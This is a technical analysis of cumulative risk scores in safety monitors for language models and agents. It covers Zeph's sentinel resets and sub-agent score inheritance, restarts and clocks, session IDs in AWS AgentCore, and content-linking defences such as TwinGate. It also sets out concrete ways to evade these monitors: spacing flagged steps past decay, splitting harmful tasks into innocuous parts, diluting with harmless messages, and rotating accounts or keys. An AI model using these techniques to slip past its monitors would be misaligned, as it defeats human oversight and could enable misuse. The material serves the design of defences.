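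### Risk passed on to sub-agents

Zeph's agent can delegate parts of its work to sub-agents, each with its own sentinel. If a sub-agent's score always started at zero, the parent could avoid the effect of its own risk score by delegating the task, so the sub-agent starts with half the parent's score when that score is 2 or more.

In practice, a sub-agent often inherits less than half its parent's score, because the code represents the inherited score as a whole number of 1.5-point flags and rounds down. A parent at 10.38 should pass on 5.19 but passes on 4.5, which falls to 3.8 when the sub-agent's first turn begins. A parent at 2.5 should pass on 1.25 but passes on nothing. The code rounds down deliberately, to avoid giving the sub-agent too high a score, but storing the inherited score as one decimal number would avoid this without making the score too low.

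Halving the parent's score is also lenient. Even without the rounding, a sub-agent would start at "critical" only if its parent had at least 16 points, twice the level at which the parent loses its tools. This may be acceptable because each sub-agent receives only the tools explicitly granted to it, but passing on the full score would be safer for a sub-agent with the same sensitive tools as its parent.

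### What an automatic reset prevents and concedes

After 16 consecutive turns at "critical", the sentinel deletes all its flags and the score drops to zero. Operators can change the number of turns, but the minimum is four.

Such a reset prevents a deadlock. If each refusal at "critical" added 1.5 points, as an ordinary policy violation does, an agent that tried two tool calls per turn would add 3 points each turn, enough to keep its score above 8 forever. Zeph avoids this loop because the gate adds no flag for refusals at "critical". But a faulty detector that raised flags every turn could still lock out an honest agent until the reset restored its access.

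According to a comment in the code, the reset applies when no new high-weight flag has arrived during those turns, but the code never checks this. It stores the turn of the latest flag, but nothing in the sentinel uses it.

With the default settings, the reset can happen only while new flags keep arriving. Without them, the list is empty after eight turns, so the agent can't remain at "critical" for the 16 turns required for a reset. If the flags arrive evenly, the agent has to collect about 2.1 points per turn to stay there. The project's test of the reset doesn't show this because it switches off decay, extends the window to 30 turns and shortens the wait to four.

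The reset therefore clears the score of agents that are still raising flags, whether the cause is a broken detector or a persistent attack. If one 2.5-point flag then arrives per turn, the score after four flags is 7.97, just short of "critical", so the agent can use its tools until the fifth. Zeph's code signals the calling program to write an entry in the audit log, so a person can investigate later, but nobody has to approve the reset first.

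If someone is available, asking them after 16 turns would be better. For agents that run unattended, the monitor could lower the score to 7 instead of 0. The agent would get its tools back, but a 2.5-point flag in the next turn would bring the score to 8.45 and stop it again. This would help an attacker much less than a reset to 0, but it would also help an honest agent with a broken detector much less.

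Zeph has a second risk score, switched off by default, which stores one total and reduces it at the start of each turn. In the project's tests, the total has a half-life of ten turns, can't exceed 1 and blocks the agent at 0.75 or above. Because of the cap, five turns without flags always end the block, however many flags came before. But if a faulty detector raises flags every turn, the agent stays blocked despite the cap.

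Zeph's sentinel also clears everything when an operator resets it or the session restarts, with no 16-turn wait.

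## What survives a restart, a new session or a new account

A monitor that keeps its risk scores only in memory loses them whenever its program stops. A crash or software update therefore clears the scores of attackers as well as those of users who were flagged by mistake. If the company deploys a new version every morning, no flag lasts more than a day, whatever half-life the engineers chose.

Saving the scores to disk preserves them through a restart. But any errors in the scores are saved too, and the monitor has to account for the time it was off.

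### A score of 4 and a 12-hour outage

Suppose a user's risk score has a half-life of 24 hours and is 4 when the server goes down. If the server comes back 12 hours later, the score should be 4 × 2^(−12/24) ≈ 2.83. To calculate this, the monitor needs the old score and the date and time of its last update. Programs often measure short intervals with a timer that resets to zero when the machine restarts, so the monitor can't use that timer to measure time across a restart.

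The table shows the possible results if users enter the elevated state at 3 and leave it below 2.

| What the monitor does after the outage | Score on return | Elevated state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with no record | 0 | At once |
| Restores the score and decays it over the outage | 2.83 | 12 hours after the restart |
| Restores the score as if no time had passed | 4 | 24 hours after the restart |

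In the last row, the user stays restricted for 12 extra hours because the company's server broke. The monitor has to save the state as well as the score, because 2.83 lies between the two thresholds.

If the monitor writes the decayed score back to disk, it must write the new time as well. If it saved 2.83 with the old time, the next read would apply the same 12 hours of decay again and give 2.00, and the read after that would give 1.41.

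Restarts and downtime can also make fixed-length restrictions last too long. If a seven-day pause starts over at every restart and the server restarts every night, the pause never ends. If the countdown stops while the program is off, a 24-hour restriction lasts three days for an agent that runs eight hours a day on someone's laptop.

A score that fades by turns, however, should not fade during an outage, because no turns pass. A score of 4 should return as 4, and the monitor has to save its turn counter.

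The safest approach is to save each flag as soon as the monitor raises it. Flags are rare enough that this adds little overhead. A monitor that saves only every ten minutes can lose up to ten minutes of flags in a crash, and those may be the important ones if a runaway agent caused the crash.

### Fail2ban's saved bans

Fail2ban, an open-source program that protects servers against password guessing, has had several of these problems. It reads a server's logs and temporarily bans an internet address after a set number of failed logins within a set period. The failed logins work like flags, and the ban is the elevated state.

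Lania (2009) reported in *logrotate restarts fail2ban resulting in early unbanning* that Fedora, a version of Linux, reloaded fail2ban as part of routine log maintenance. Each reload lifted the existing bans before they were due to expire. A Fedora developer replied that the underlying bug was that fail2ban "forgets about its state" when it restarts. An update stopped the maintenance job from reloading the program, but a crash would presumably still have lifted every ban.

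Later versions of fail2ban keep bans in a small database, along with the time each ban began. According to the manual, Fail2Ban's *jail.conf*, this lets the program reinstate bans after a restart and continue reading each log from where it stopped. NetBSD's *pkgsrc-Changes archive* (2020) lists a fix under which fail2ban restores a ban only if it has not expired, counting from its original start. A seven-day ban that began on Monday at noon therefore has four days left if the server restarts on Thursday at noon.

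A monitor can store either the start time or the end time of a restriction. If it stores the start time and takes the length from its current settings, any change to the length also applies to people who are already restricted. This is useful when the company shortens the period, but lengthening it is unfair to anyone who was promised an earlier end date in their notice.

Fail2ban also deletes old bans from its database, by default after 24 hours. According to an answer to the forum question *how does fail2ban 0 9 database storage actually works*, version 0.9 did this regardless of how long the ban was meant to last. A month-long ban held as long as the program kept running, but was lost if the server restarted on the third day. Deleting records early can therefore change how the monitor treats people, unlike a late expiry sweep.

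Bans that survive a restart can also lock out legitimate users. In the forum thread *Fail2ban keeps blocking IPs that had problems before but don't anymore*, an administrator describes setting up a phone app for travelling colleagues. If a colleague mistyped the password, the app kept retrying until fail2ban banned them. The administrator would switch fail2ban off, help the colleague correct the password and switch it back on, and fail2ban would immediately ban the colleague again. Others in the thread explained that fail2ban reread the old log entries when it started, and recommended lifting the ban with an explicit command.

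Rereading the log may also explain the problem reported in *fail2ban keeps banning on restart*. An administrator wanted restarts to clear all bans, so he switched off the database, but the bans still came back. Similarly, if a safety monitor can rebuild scores from a log of flags, and a reviewer clears someone's score but leaves the false flags in the log, the next rebuild will restore the score.

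### False flags that outlive their cause

A faulty classifier can raise false flags on thousands of users before anyone notices. In May 2025, developers withdrew a change to fail2ban that treated every invalid login key as a failure, because it would have banned legitimate users with several keys (Debian *changelog*, 2025). Withdrawing the rule prevents new bans of this kind but doesn't by itself remove any already in the database.

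Suppose a broken classifier gives an honest user eight false flags within an hour, each worth 1 point, just before engineers repair it. With a 24-hour half-life, her score takes two days to fall from 8 to the exit threshold of 2. If the monitor kept scores only in memory, restarting it to deploy the repair would have cleared them.

Engineers can correct saved scores only if the monitor records the classifier and version that raised each flag. Under exponential decay, they can then subtract what remains of each false flag, which is its weight × 2^(−age/half-life). This doesn't work if the monitor has capped the score, because some points were never added to the total.

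When false flags are removed from a user's score, the elevated state needs correcting too. If the score is 5 and false flags contributed 2.4 points, the corrected score is 2.6. That is above the exit threshold, so the user would stay restricted, even though their genuine flags may never have reached the entry threshold of 3. Replaying the remaining flags in order is the reliable way to find the correct state.

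### Clocks and copies

A wrong clock distorts decaying scores as well as expiry dates. If the clock jumps a day ahead, every score with a 24-hour half-life appears to halve. If the monitor only calculates scores when it reads them, they return to normal once someone corrects the clock. But if it stores a running total and a new flag arrives before the correction, it saves a total based on the wrongly reduced score, and correcting the clock doesn't fix it.

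That save also leaves a timestamp in the future. After the correction, the score's age is negative, so the decay formula raises the score. A score dated six hours ahead, for example, comes out 19% too high. The monitor should treat negative ages as zero and alert an engineer.

Time zones can cause the same trouble without a faulty clock. Fail2ban's manual warns that when a log entry doesn't state its time zone, the program assumes its own system's time zone. Suppose an application logs a failed login at 12:00 Greenwich time without stating the zone, and fail2ban runs on a machine set to a time zone two hours ahead. The failure then looks two hours old when it arrives. If only failures from the last ten minutes count towards a ban, none of the application's failed logins would count.

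Large services run on many servers, and if each keeps its own scores, a user's flags may be split among them. Suppose four servers share the traffic at random and the threshold is 3 points. If a user raises three 1-point flags, the chance that all three reach the same server is only 1 in 16. Even without decay, it could take nine flags for any server to reach the threshold. Sending every message in a conversation to the same server solves this for a session score, but not for an account score, because an account may have several conversations open on different servers.

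The servers can share one database instead, but two flags that arrive together may still be counted as one. Both servers read a score of 2, add 1 and save 3, rather than 4. As with deletions during a sweep, the remedy is a single indivisible step, which here reads the score, adds 1 and saves the result.

Exponential decay also allows a simpler method. Instead of shrinking old flags, the monitor can make new ones larger. It measures time t from a fixed date and stores one total per user, to which each flag adds

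weight × 2^(t / half-life).

The monitor calculates the current score by multiplying the total by 2^(−t / half-life). With a half-life of 24 hours, 1-point flags at hours 0, 24 and 48 add 1, 2 and 4, for a total of 7. At hour 72 the score is 7/8 = 0.875, the same as under the ordinary method. Servers can add to the total without reading it first, and an engineer can merge separate totals from two servers by adding them.

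The stored numbers double every half-life, so with a one-day half-life they exceed what a standard floating-point number can hold after about 1,024 days. Before then, the monitor has to move its starting date. This method also makes clock errors worse, because a server whose clock is a day ahead adds each flag at twice its correct weight and the error stays in the total.

### When the monitor can't reach its records

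If the database is down, the monitor can't look up anyone's score. It can treat every score as zero (failing open), which suspends all restrictions during the outage. Or it can refuse requests until the database returns (failing closed), which locks out every honest user too.

The choice can depend on the request. Someone asking for a recipe poses little danger whatever their score, and the monitor can still check the message itself. An agent about to transfer money can usually wait ten minutes. Each server could also keep a recent copy of the scores and keep decaying them during the outage. It would miss only new flags from other servers, and it could save its own flags until the outage ends.

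This is one of the decisions that a proposal for the vLLM Semantic Router asks developers to settle in advance. The router is open-source software that sits in front of several language models and decides how to handle each request. vLLM's *research: add cumulative multi-turn and per-caller risk scoring* (2026), posted on GitHub on 15 July, states that the router had no working risk score at the time and lists what one would need:

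- rules for decay, TTL, minimum evidence and conflicting evidence;
- a choice between failing open and failing closed for each class of risk;
- tests for restarts, simultaneous requests, several copies of the router, and poisoning, in which someone deliberately corrupts the record;
- a traceable reason for every effect the score has on a request;
- a trial run that measures false positives and false negatives before the score affects anyone;
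- no permanent global reputation score.

Fixed safety and access rules would take priority over the score, so a low score could never unlock something forbidden.

The proposal is a plan without results, so it shows only which problems the developers expected. Its approach to persistence seems sensible. A session score has to work without permanent storage, so a restart may erase it. This is tolerable if the conversation survives, because the monitor can rebuild the score by running its classifier over the old messages. The project would add a score for a caller across sessions only after it has rules for privacy and retention and a trustworthy way to identify callers.

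The proposal also rules out automatically passing risk between agents, as Zeph does with its sub-agents, unless developers have first defined which agents trust each other.

### Who decides when a session begins

A session score resets to zero when the user opens a new chat. For agents, the boundary between sessions is less obvious and can depend on an identifier that the calling program chooses.

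One example is AgentCore, a platform for running agents made by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. An agent's calls to outside tools pass through a gateway, which can apply what AWS calls temporal policies, rules that depend on what the agent has already done in the session. For example, a rule can forbid a fourth money transfer within five minutes. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS announcement that HKU SPACE AI Hub reproduced in August, says the rules run outside the agent's own code, so the agent can't tamper with them.

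According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the application creates a session ID and sends it with every request. The gateway keeps one history for each combination of session ID and authenticated caller, and the session expires after 24 hours without activity. A new ID starts an empty history, so the count of transfers restarts at zero. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that this kind of limit is "not a security control against a determined caller".

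If the application is trustworthy but instructions planted in a web page have misled the agent, the agent still can't escape the limit by starting a new session. On AWS's platform, the session ID is inside a signed token that the agent can't read or change.

The choice of ID determines which actions add up:

| One session ID for each | What adds up | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | The rules have no history to check |
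| Task | The steps of one job | The application must track which requests belong to which job |
| Conversation | Everything in one chat | A new chat resets the limits |
| User | All of that user's chats | Unrelated tasks share the same limits |
| Service | Everyone's actions | One user can use up another's limit |

AWS recommends starting with one session ID per conversation, and using one per user for limits such as ten transfers a day. The situation in the last row can also arise by accident, because if the gateway doesn't authenticate callers, everyone who sends the same session ID shares one history.

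The rules are also limited in time, since each condition can look back at most 24 hours, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. In AWS's example, a healthcare agent that has read a patient's record may not contact outside services for the rest of the session. But a session in regular use can apparently last more than 24 hours, and the ban would then lapse while the record might still be in the agent's context.

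Adding or changing a temporal policy ends all active sessions that depend on it. The next request gets an error, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS does this to avoid judging old events by new rules, which is reasonable, but it makes a policy update similar to a restart. The effect of losing the history depends on the rule. It lifts a ban on outside calls that began when the agent read patient data, but if a sale requires prior approval, it blocks the sale until someone approves it again.

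A record for each account survives a new chat but not a new account. The protection it adds depends on how hard it is to get a new account and how reliably the monitor can match requests to accounts. The vLLM proposal forbids inferring identity from the text of a request or from labels that any caller can set. Labels that callers can set would let people escape their own scores or raise flags in another user's name.

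### Linking requests by their content

Two recent systems try to recognise the pieces of one harmful task without knowing who sent them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume in *TwinGate* that the service has no reliable names, addresses or session IDs. Their system turns each request into two vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text. One vector represents the request's literal meaning, and the other comes from a model trained to give similar vectors to pieces of the same harmful task, even when their wording and topic differ.

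When a request arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with almost the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise it searches the second set of vectors and blocks the request if any earlier request is close enough.

Sun and colleagues built a data set of 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks. On tasks that weren't in the training data, TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a smaller test, the first block came at piece 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. They also tried requiring more matching earlier requests before blocking. Recall fell from 77% with one match to 73% with two and 51% with three.

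TwinGate also worked fairly well against an automated attacker that could react to blocks. The attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate, or 18% when the attacker had full access to the system's models. But *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that any defence that works by linking requests is limited when the service can't link the identities behind them.

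At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the honest heavy user, who sends 50 messages a day, would have one blocked about every ten days, possibly because a stranger had asked about something related. TwinGate could also spread mistakes by repeating earlier decisions. If it wrongly blocks a common question, it will block later users who ask nearly the same thing, for as long as it keeps that decision.

TwinGate's memory is also short. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor can hold about 6 million requests for each of the two sets of vectors. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate used in the storage test, the processor would fill up in 100 minutes. TwinGate then merges similar old requests into one entry and discards the entries that have gone longest without a match.

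Sun and colleagues tested this with the pieces of each attack spread as far apart as possible. Detection stayed close to its normal level when the memory could hold 25% of all requests in the test, but was clearly worse at 15%. The 25% result is encouraging, but a real service keeps receiving requests, so there is no fixed total to take 25% of. At 1,000 requests a second, a quarter of one day's traffic would fill four processors for each set of vectors, and a quarter of a month's would fill 108.

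In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues leave the decision to a language model. A small retrieval model searches a bank of past requests for those that seem to serve the same goal as a new request. A guardrail model then evaluates them and the new request together as a single task.

The retrieval model has only 22 million parameters, but it outperformed general-purpose models more than 25 times its size. For reworded requests, its top ten results included on average 65% of the other pieces of the same task, compared with 59% for the best of the larger models. The Llama-3.1-8B guardrail recognised 50% of harmful tasks when given one retrieved request and 77% when given five. Its precision fell from 93% to 91%, although it would be lower in ordinary traffic, where harmful tasks are presumably much rarer than in the benchmark.

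Better retrieval alone wouldn't close the remaining gap. When the researchers gave the same guardrail five genuine pieces of each task instead of search results, it still missed 22%.

They also hid the pieces among 50,000 real messages to ChatGPT. The top search result belonged to the right task 96% of the time, but this fell to 77% when they added requests on similar topics from other tasks. In the most difficult version of the test, the retrieval models put the right task first for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. A large service has many users asking about similar topics, so its bank would contain many requests that look related but belong to different tasks. The test measured only the search, so it doesn't show how often the guardrail would have mistaken different users' harmless questions for parts of one harmful plan.

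Liao and colleagues describe their method as a monitoring and triage tool, not a complete defence. They acknowledge that a company using it would have to keep and search sensitive histories, which raises questions of consent, retention and access. Sun and colleagues write that storing vectors forever would violate privacy principles.

An ordinary risk score uses only the honest heavy user's flags, about 18 a year. A system that links requests by content would have to process all 18,250 of her messages and keep as many as its memory allowed, because it can't predict which harmless-looking message will later turn out to be part of something harmful.

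## What an attacker gains by waiting

If old flags count for less over time, an attacker can spread a harmful task over a long enough period to stay below the threshold, even if the monitor saves every flag and recognises every returning user. The decay rule determines how long that takes.

### The shortest gap between flagged steps

Suppose each harmful step raises one flag of weight w, the threshold is T and the half-life is h. A new flag leaves the score below T only if the score was below T − w just before. The fastest way to stay unnoticed is therefore to bring the score just short of T, wait until it falls just below T − w, and then take the next step. Under exponential decay, that wait lasts

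minimum gap = h × log₂(T / (T − w)).

An attacker who waits long enough between flags can continue indefinitely without the score reaching the threshold T. In the running example, each flag adds 1 point and T is 3, so the minimum gap is h × log₂(1.5), or about 0.585 half-lives. If every gap is shorter than that, the score climbs until it crosses the threshold.

The first three flags can come almost at once. The first two bring the score to 2, and after a moment's decay the third brings it to just under 3. The attacker must wait a full gap before each later flag, so a task with twelve flagged steps needs nine gaps.

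| Half-life | Minimum gap | Shortest time for twelve flagged steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 hours | 5 days |
| 7 days | 4.1 days | 37 days |
| 30 days | 17.5 days | 158 days |

Decay therefore imposes a minimum delay on the attack but doesn't prevent it. The delay grows in proportion to the half-life but is always finite. Without decay, the third flag would put the account in the elevated state however long the attacker had waited.

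Heavier flags take longer to wait out. With the same threshold of 3, a flag worth 2 points requires a gap of 1.58 half-lives, and one worth half a point requires only 0.26. A flag worth 3 or more points reaches the threshold by itself, so waiting doesn't help.

The other decay rules also set a minimum delay. A steady drain of 1.5 points a day removes one flag every 16 hours, so twelve flagged steps take at least six days. A 48-hour window allows two flags in any 48 hours, so the same task takes at least ten days. The window delays the attacker longer only because it counts every flag in full for two days, and it counts the honest user's flags the same way.

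In practice an attacker would need to wait longer than these minimums. They don't know the weights, the threshold or the half-life, they usually can't see their score, and their harmless messages will sometimes raise false flags.

### Steps that raise no flag

The table counts only flagged steps. A step that raises no flag adds nothing to the score, so the attacker can take it at any time, whatever the decay rate.

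Brown and colleagues studied such steps with a set of tests called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. Its main part is 50 multiple-choice biology questions that small models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse to answer. In the attack they tested, a small model without safeguards splits a question into innocent-looking parts, sends them to a stronger model and combines the answers. The small model could call the stronger model at most twelve times per question.

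GPT-5 answered 1% of the questions correctly when asked directly, and the split version of the attack got 51% right. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 46%. Guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right, so the 51% and 46% figures somewhat overstate the help the attacker received.

The classifier Llama Guard 3 did only slightly better than guessing on these parts. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, was 0.60 on the parts and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. After training on a fifth of the attack prompts, it reached 0.76 on the parts and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

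A monitor with an AUC of 0.76 catches few harmful prompts if it has to keep false flags rare. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. If the monitor's threshold is set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, as in the example of the honest heavy user, it flags only about 2% of the harmful ones. A task split into twelve parts would then raise no flag about four times in five.

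This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. The harmless prompts in the test were parts of similar technical questions, while most real messages don't resemble biology exam questions and are easy to clear. A monitor can also count refusals as flags. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts, so a twelve-part task would have drawn about six refusals. If each added a point, the attacker would have to wait through three gaps, totaling 42 hours with a half-life of one day or 12 days with a half-life of seven days.

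### When a delay is worth having

An attacker who waits for a risk score to decay still has every answer the model gave before the pause. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Such a group could pause for a week and resume where it stopped.

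A delay can still defeat an attack if the target changes in the meantime. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's report race to exploit software flaws before the owners install the fix, and five days may be enough for many owners to install it. Several influence campaigns were timed to national elections, and much of their material would be useless afterward. Some attackers will also lose interest, although those who are paid a salary probably won't.

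A delay also gives others time to notice the attacker, and discovery through a tip doesn't depend on a score reaching a threshold. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic this way after a tip from outside investigators, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

The same delay may hardly hinder an attacker working on a long project. One group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. An extra month probably matters little to someone developing a ballistic missile.

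Anthropic reports how long several operations, or parts of them, lasted. For each duration, the table shows the largest number of 1-point flags that one account could raise in that time without reaching 3 points.

| Activity | Duration | Half-life 1 day | Half-life 7 days | Half-life 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours | 3 | 3 | 3 |
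| Theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | About 4 days | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Attacks using one stolen key to an AI service | About 3 weeks | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| A hacktivist's campaign on stolen keys | 1 month | 54 | 10 | 4 |

The half-life makes almost no difference for an attack that takes hours, because even a score that halves every day would reach the threshold if the attack raised more than a few flags. It matters for campaigns that last weeks. With a one-day half-life, an attacker could raise 54 flags over a month without reaching the threshold, which is more than many tasks would need. With a seven-day half-life, the attacker could raise only ten.

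These durations are a poor guide to how long misuse usually lasts. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and it could choose only from operations it had found, so anyone patient enough to stay below every threshold would be missing from the report. The shorter durations also cover only the quickest part of an operation and exclude the weeks of preparation that may have come first.

The cases are better evidence of how attackers currently avoid detection, which is mostly by dividing the work. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware spread his activity over 16 single-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he split the work across later, smaller sessions.

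The group described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* also split its intrusions into requests that each looked plausible in isolation. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic still stopped the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts. If a monitor scored the whole account, the obvious next step for attackers who can't easily get another account would be to wait for the score to decay.

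### A thousand steps at one a day

A minimum delay can be enough if the attack needs very many steps. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) calculated this in *Blacklight* for programs that recognise images. An attacker can try to make such a program mistake one object for another by changing an image very slightly, seeing how the answer changes, and repeating this thousands of times. Blacklight computes a fingerprint of 50 short codes from every image it receives, and rejects any image that shares more than 25 codes with an earlier one.

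The operator can't store fingerprints forever, so Blacklight deletes them all at once at regular intervals, for example once a day. A patient attacker can stop at the first rejection and continue after the next reset.

Li and colleagues ran this strategy 100 times with each of five attack methods on a standard set of small images. The fastest method needed 1,092 resets on average and the slowest 65,837. With daily resets, the fastest would take three years and the slowest 180.

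The fastest method sent 1,125 images in those 1,092 days, or about one a day. It took that long because the attack needs about a thousand steps. If the operator emptied the memory every hour, the same attack would take about 45 days. A twelve-step task at one step per day would take less than two weeks.

Better attack methods would shorten the delay because they need fewer steps, and they would also be harder to detect. When Li and colleagues thinned the recorded attacks to ten images each, Blacklight detected between 31% and 100% of them, depending on the method. Brown and colleagues note that a later detector of the same general type failed against an attack that adapted to it. The three-year estimate is therefore best read as applying to the methods of 2020.

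With an earlier defence, Stateful Detection, an attacker didn't even have to wait for the reset, because each detection of an attack image cleared the defence's memory. The assumption was that banning the account would end the attack. In the Blacklight tests, Stateful Detection flagged fewer than 2% of attack images, and attackers who continued from other accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. Blacklight kept its memory after a detection and rejected every image it recognised, and none of the attacks against it succeeded within 100,000 images.

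### On-off attacks

Engineers who design trust scores for computer networks have dealt with patient attackers for about twenty years. In *Attacks on trust evaluation in distributed networks*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2006) simulated several attacks on such scores in ad hoc networks, where wireless devices relay each other's messages without central equipment. Each device rates the others on their behavior, and a high score means a device is trustworthy.

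Many of these systems multiply old evidence by a "forgetting factor" below 1 at each update, so its weight decays exponentially. An on-off attacker behaves badly for a while, behaves well until that evidence has decayed enough, and then starts again.

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) found in simulations that the order of good and bad behaviour affects a trust score when older evidence counts for less. In one pattern, a device behaved well for 70 seconds and badly for 30. An older scheme that gave more weight to recent evidence produced higher scores when the bad period came first. The paper's own scheme keeps a record of past behaviour and increases the penalty with each further bad act, and its scores were about the same in either order.

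Another remedy is to let trust fall faster than it rises. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) applies this to video streaming in which viewers' computers pass pieces of the video to one another. An attacker mixes corrupted pieces with clean ones to keep its trust score above the threshold. The system has to tolerate some corrupted pieces, because a bad connection produces them too. The paper calls a system resistant if a run of corrupted pieces lowers trust by more than an equally long run of clean pieces raises it.

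Under that definition, an attacker can still corrupt one piece in six and keep a steady trust score if each corrupted piece lowers it as much as five clean pieces raise it. The rule reduces the rate of harm, just as a longer half-life does.

*A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) takes the asymmetry almost as far as it can go. Its scores run from −1 to +1, and when a device's current score falls below zero, the new average weights that score at 0.999 and the previous average at 0.001. A device with an average of 0.9 that scores −0.5 drops to about −0.499 in one update, so an attacker can't build up a good reputation and use it to offset later bad behavior. But a device with a temporary fault loses its reputation just as fast.

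In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) studied redemption schemes, the rules by which a device regains trust, and proposed one meant to separate temporary errors from malicious behaviour disguised as errors. The same problem arises in a safety monitor when two users each trigger a flag every three weeks, one by accident and one deliberately. Their scores are identical, so only the content of the flagged messages could distinguish them.

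### Harmless messages instead of waiting

If the score decays by turns rather than clock time, an attacker can send harmless messages instead of waiting. Suppose the score has a half-life of 20 turns, each flag adds 1 point and the threshold is 3. To stay below the threshold, the attacker must space flags at least 0.585 × 20, or about 12, turns apart. A task with twelve flagged steps then needs roughly 100 harmless messages, which a program could send in minutes.

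Dilution also works against a monitor that rereads a user's latest messages. Brown and colleagues tested a rolling window, in which a model reads as many recent prompts as it can at once, about 30 in their set-up. The method worked when a large share of the prompts were harmful. But if the attacker sends more than 30 harmless prompts between any two parts of the task, the window never contains more than one part, which looks innocent alone.

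Stolen keys can have a similar effect without any extra messages. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report rotated among stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. If a monitor had scored each key separately, the owners' ordinary work would have diluted his activity.

Instead of a rolling window, Brown and colleagues use a buffer of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts. A tuned version of Llama Guard scores every prompt as it arrives. A new prompt replaces the least suspicious one in the buffer if its score is higher. A model then reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system refuses the user's later requests.

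A rolling window drops a prompt after any 30 new ones, and a time-to-live drops it after a set time. The buffer drops a prompt only when more suspicious prompts replace it, so an attacker can't remove the evidence by waiting a year or by sending a thousand recipe requests that all score low.

The improvement depended on the model that read the buffer. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller tuned Llama Guard, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The stronger model was apparently better at recognising that separate prompts belonged to one plan.

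The buffer can still lose evidence because it uses unreliable scores to choose which prompts to keep. Suppose a user sends 400 prompts, four of which are parts of a harmful task. At an AUC of 0.76, a harmful prompt scores lower than about 95 of the 396 harmless ones on average, and the buffer has room for only 30 prompts. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, only about a third of the harmful parts would get in. Harmless prompts on unrelated topics would displace fewer harmful ones, so an attacker would dilute most effectively with questions close to the real subject. Brown and colleagues report that dilution still raised false positives considerably for every classifier they tried.

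One set of their results seems to show the opposite. At a setting that caught 90% of harmful cases, precision for single prompts fell from 16% when one prompt in ten was harmful to 0.4% when one in 400 was. The buffer's precision stayed between 13% and 19%, even when only one prompt in 4,000 was harmful. (The paper also lists false-positive rates for these tests, but the numbers are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users flagged.)

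The comparison favors the buffer because precision for single prompts has to fall as harmful prompts become rarer, while the share of harmful users in the test can stay the same. The steady figure at one in 4,000 is also hard to believe. Users in the main test had at most 400 prompts, so at that rate at least nine in ten "harmful" users would have sent no harmful prompt. A detector could catch 90% of the harmful users only by flagging nearly everyone. Unless the researchers used much longer histories for these figures, the precision at that rate mostly reflects how many harmful users they put in the test.

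Like any memory that doesn't fade, the buffer also accumulates false flags. The honest heavy user gets one every 20 days, so after 600 days her buffer could consist entirely of wrongly flagged prompts. Unlike a plain sum of points, the model that reads the buffer might clear her because the prompts have nothing in common. But the tests don't show whether it would, because the test histories ended at 400 prompts, which she sends in eight days.

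## Choosing the decay rate and the threshold

A longer half-life makes a patient attacker wait longer between flagged steps, but false flags also count against honest users for longer. Choosing a half-life therefore starts with how often honest users trigger false flags and how much the company is willing to restrict those users.

### What a half-life costs honest users

A flag of weight w contributes w × 2^(−t/h) points after t days, where h is the half-life in days. Over the flag's whole life this adds up to w × h / ln 2 point-days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a half-life of 7 days, for example, a 1-point flag adds as much in total as a full point that lasts 10.1 days and then vanishes. If a user raises r false flags a day, her average score is therefore

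average = r × w × h / ln 2.

The score also moves around this average. If the flags are independent, its variance is

variance = r × w² × h / (2 ln 2).

The extra 2 appears because the variance depends on the square of each flag's contribution, which fades twice as fast as the contribution itself. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average.

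The honest heavy user triggers 0.05 false flags a day, each worth 1 point. For a threshold of 3, the table shows the burden on her and the attacker's minimum gap between flagged steps.

| Half-life | Her average score | Standard deviation | Share of time at 3 or above | Attacker's minimum gap | Flags per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.19 | Practically none | 14 hours | 624 |
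| 7 days | 0.5 | 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 4.1 days | 89 |
| 30 days | 2.2 | 1.04 | 20% | 17.5 days | 21 |

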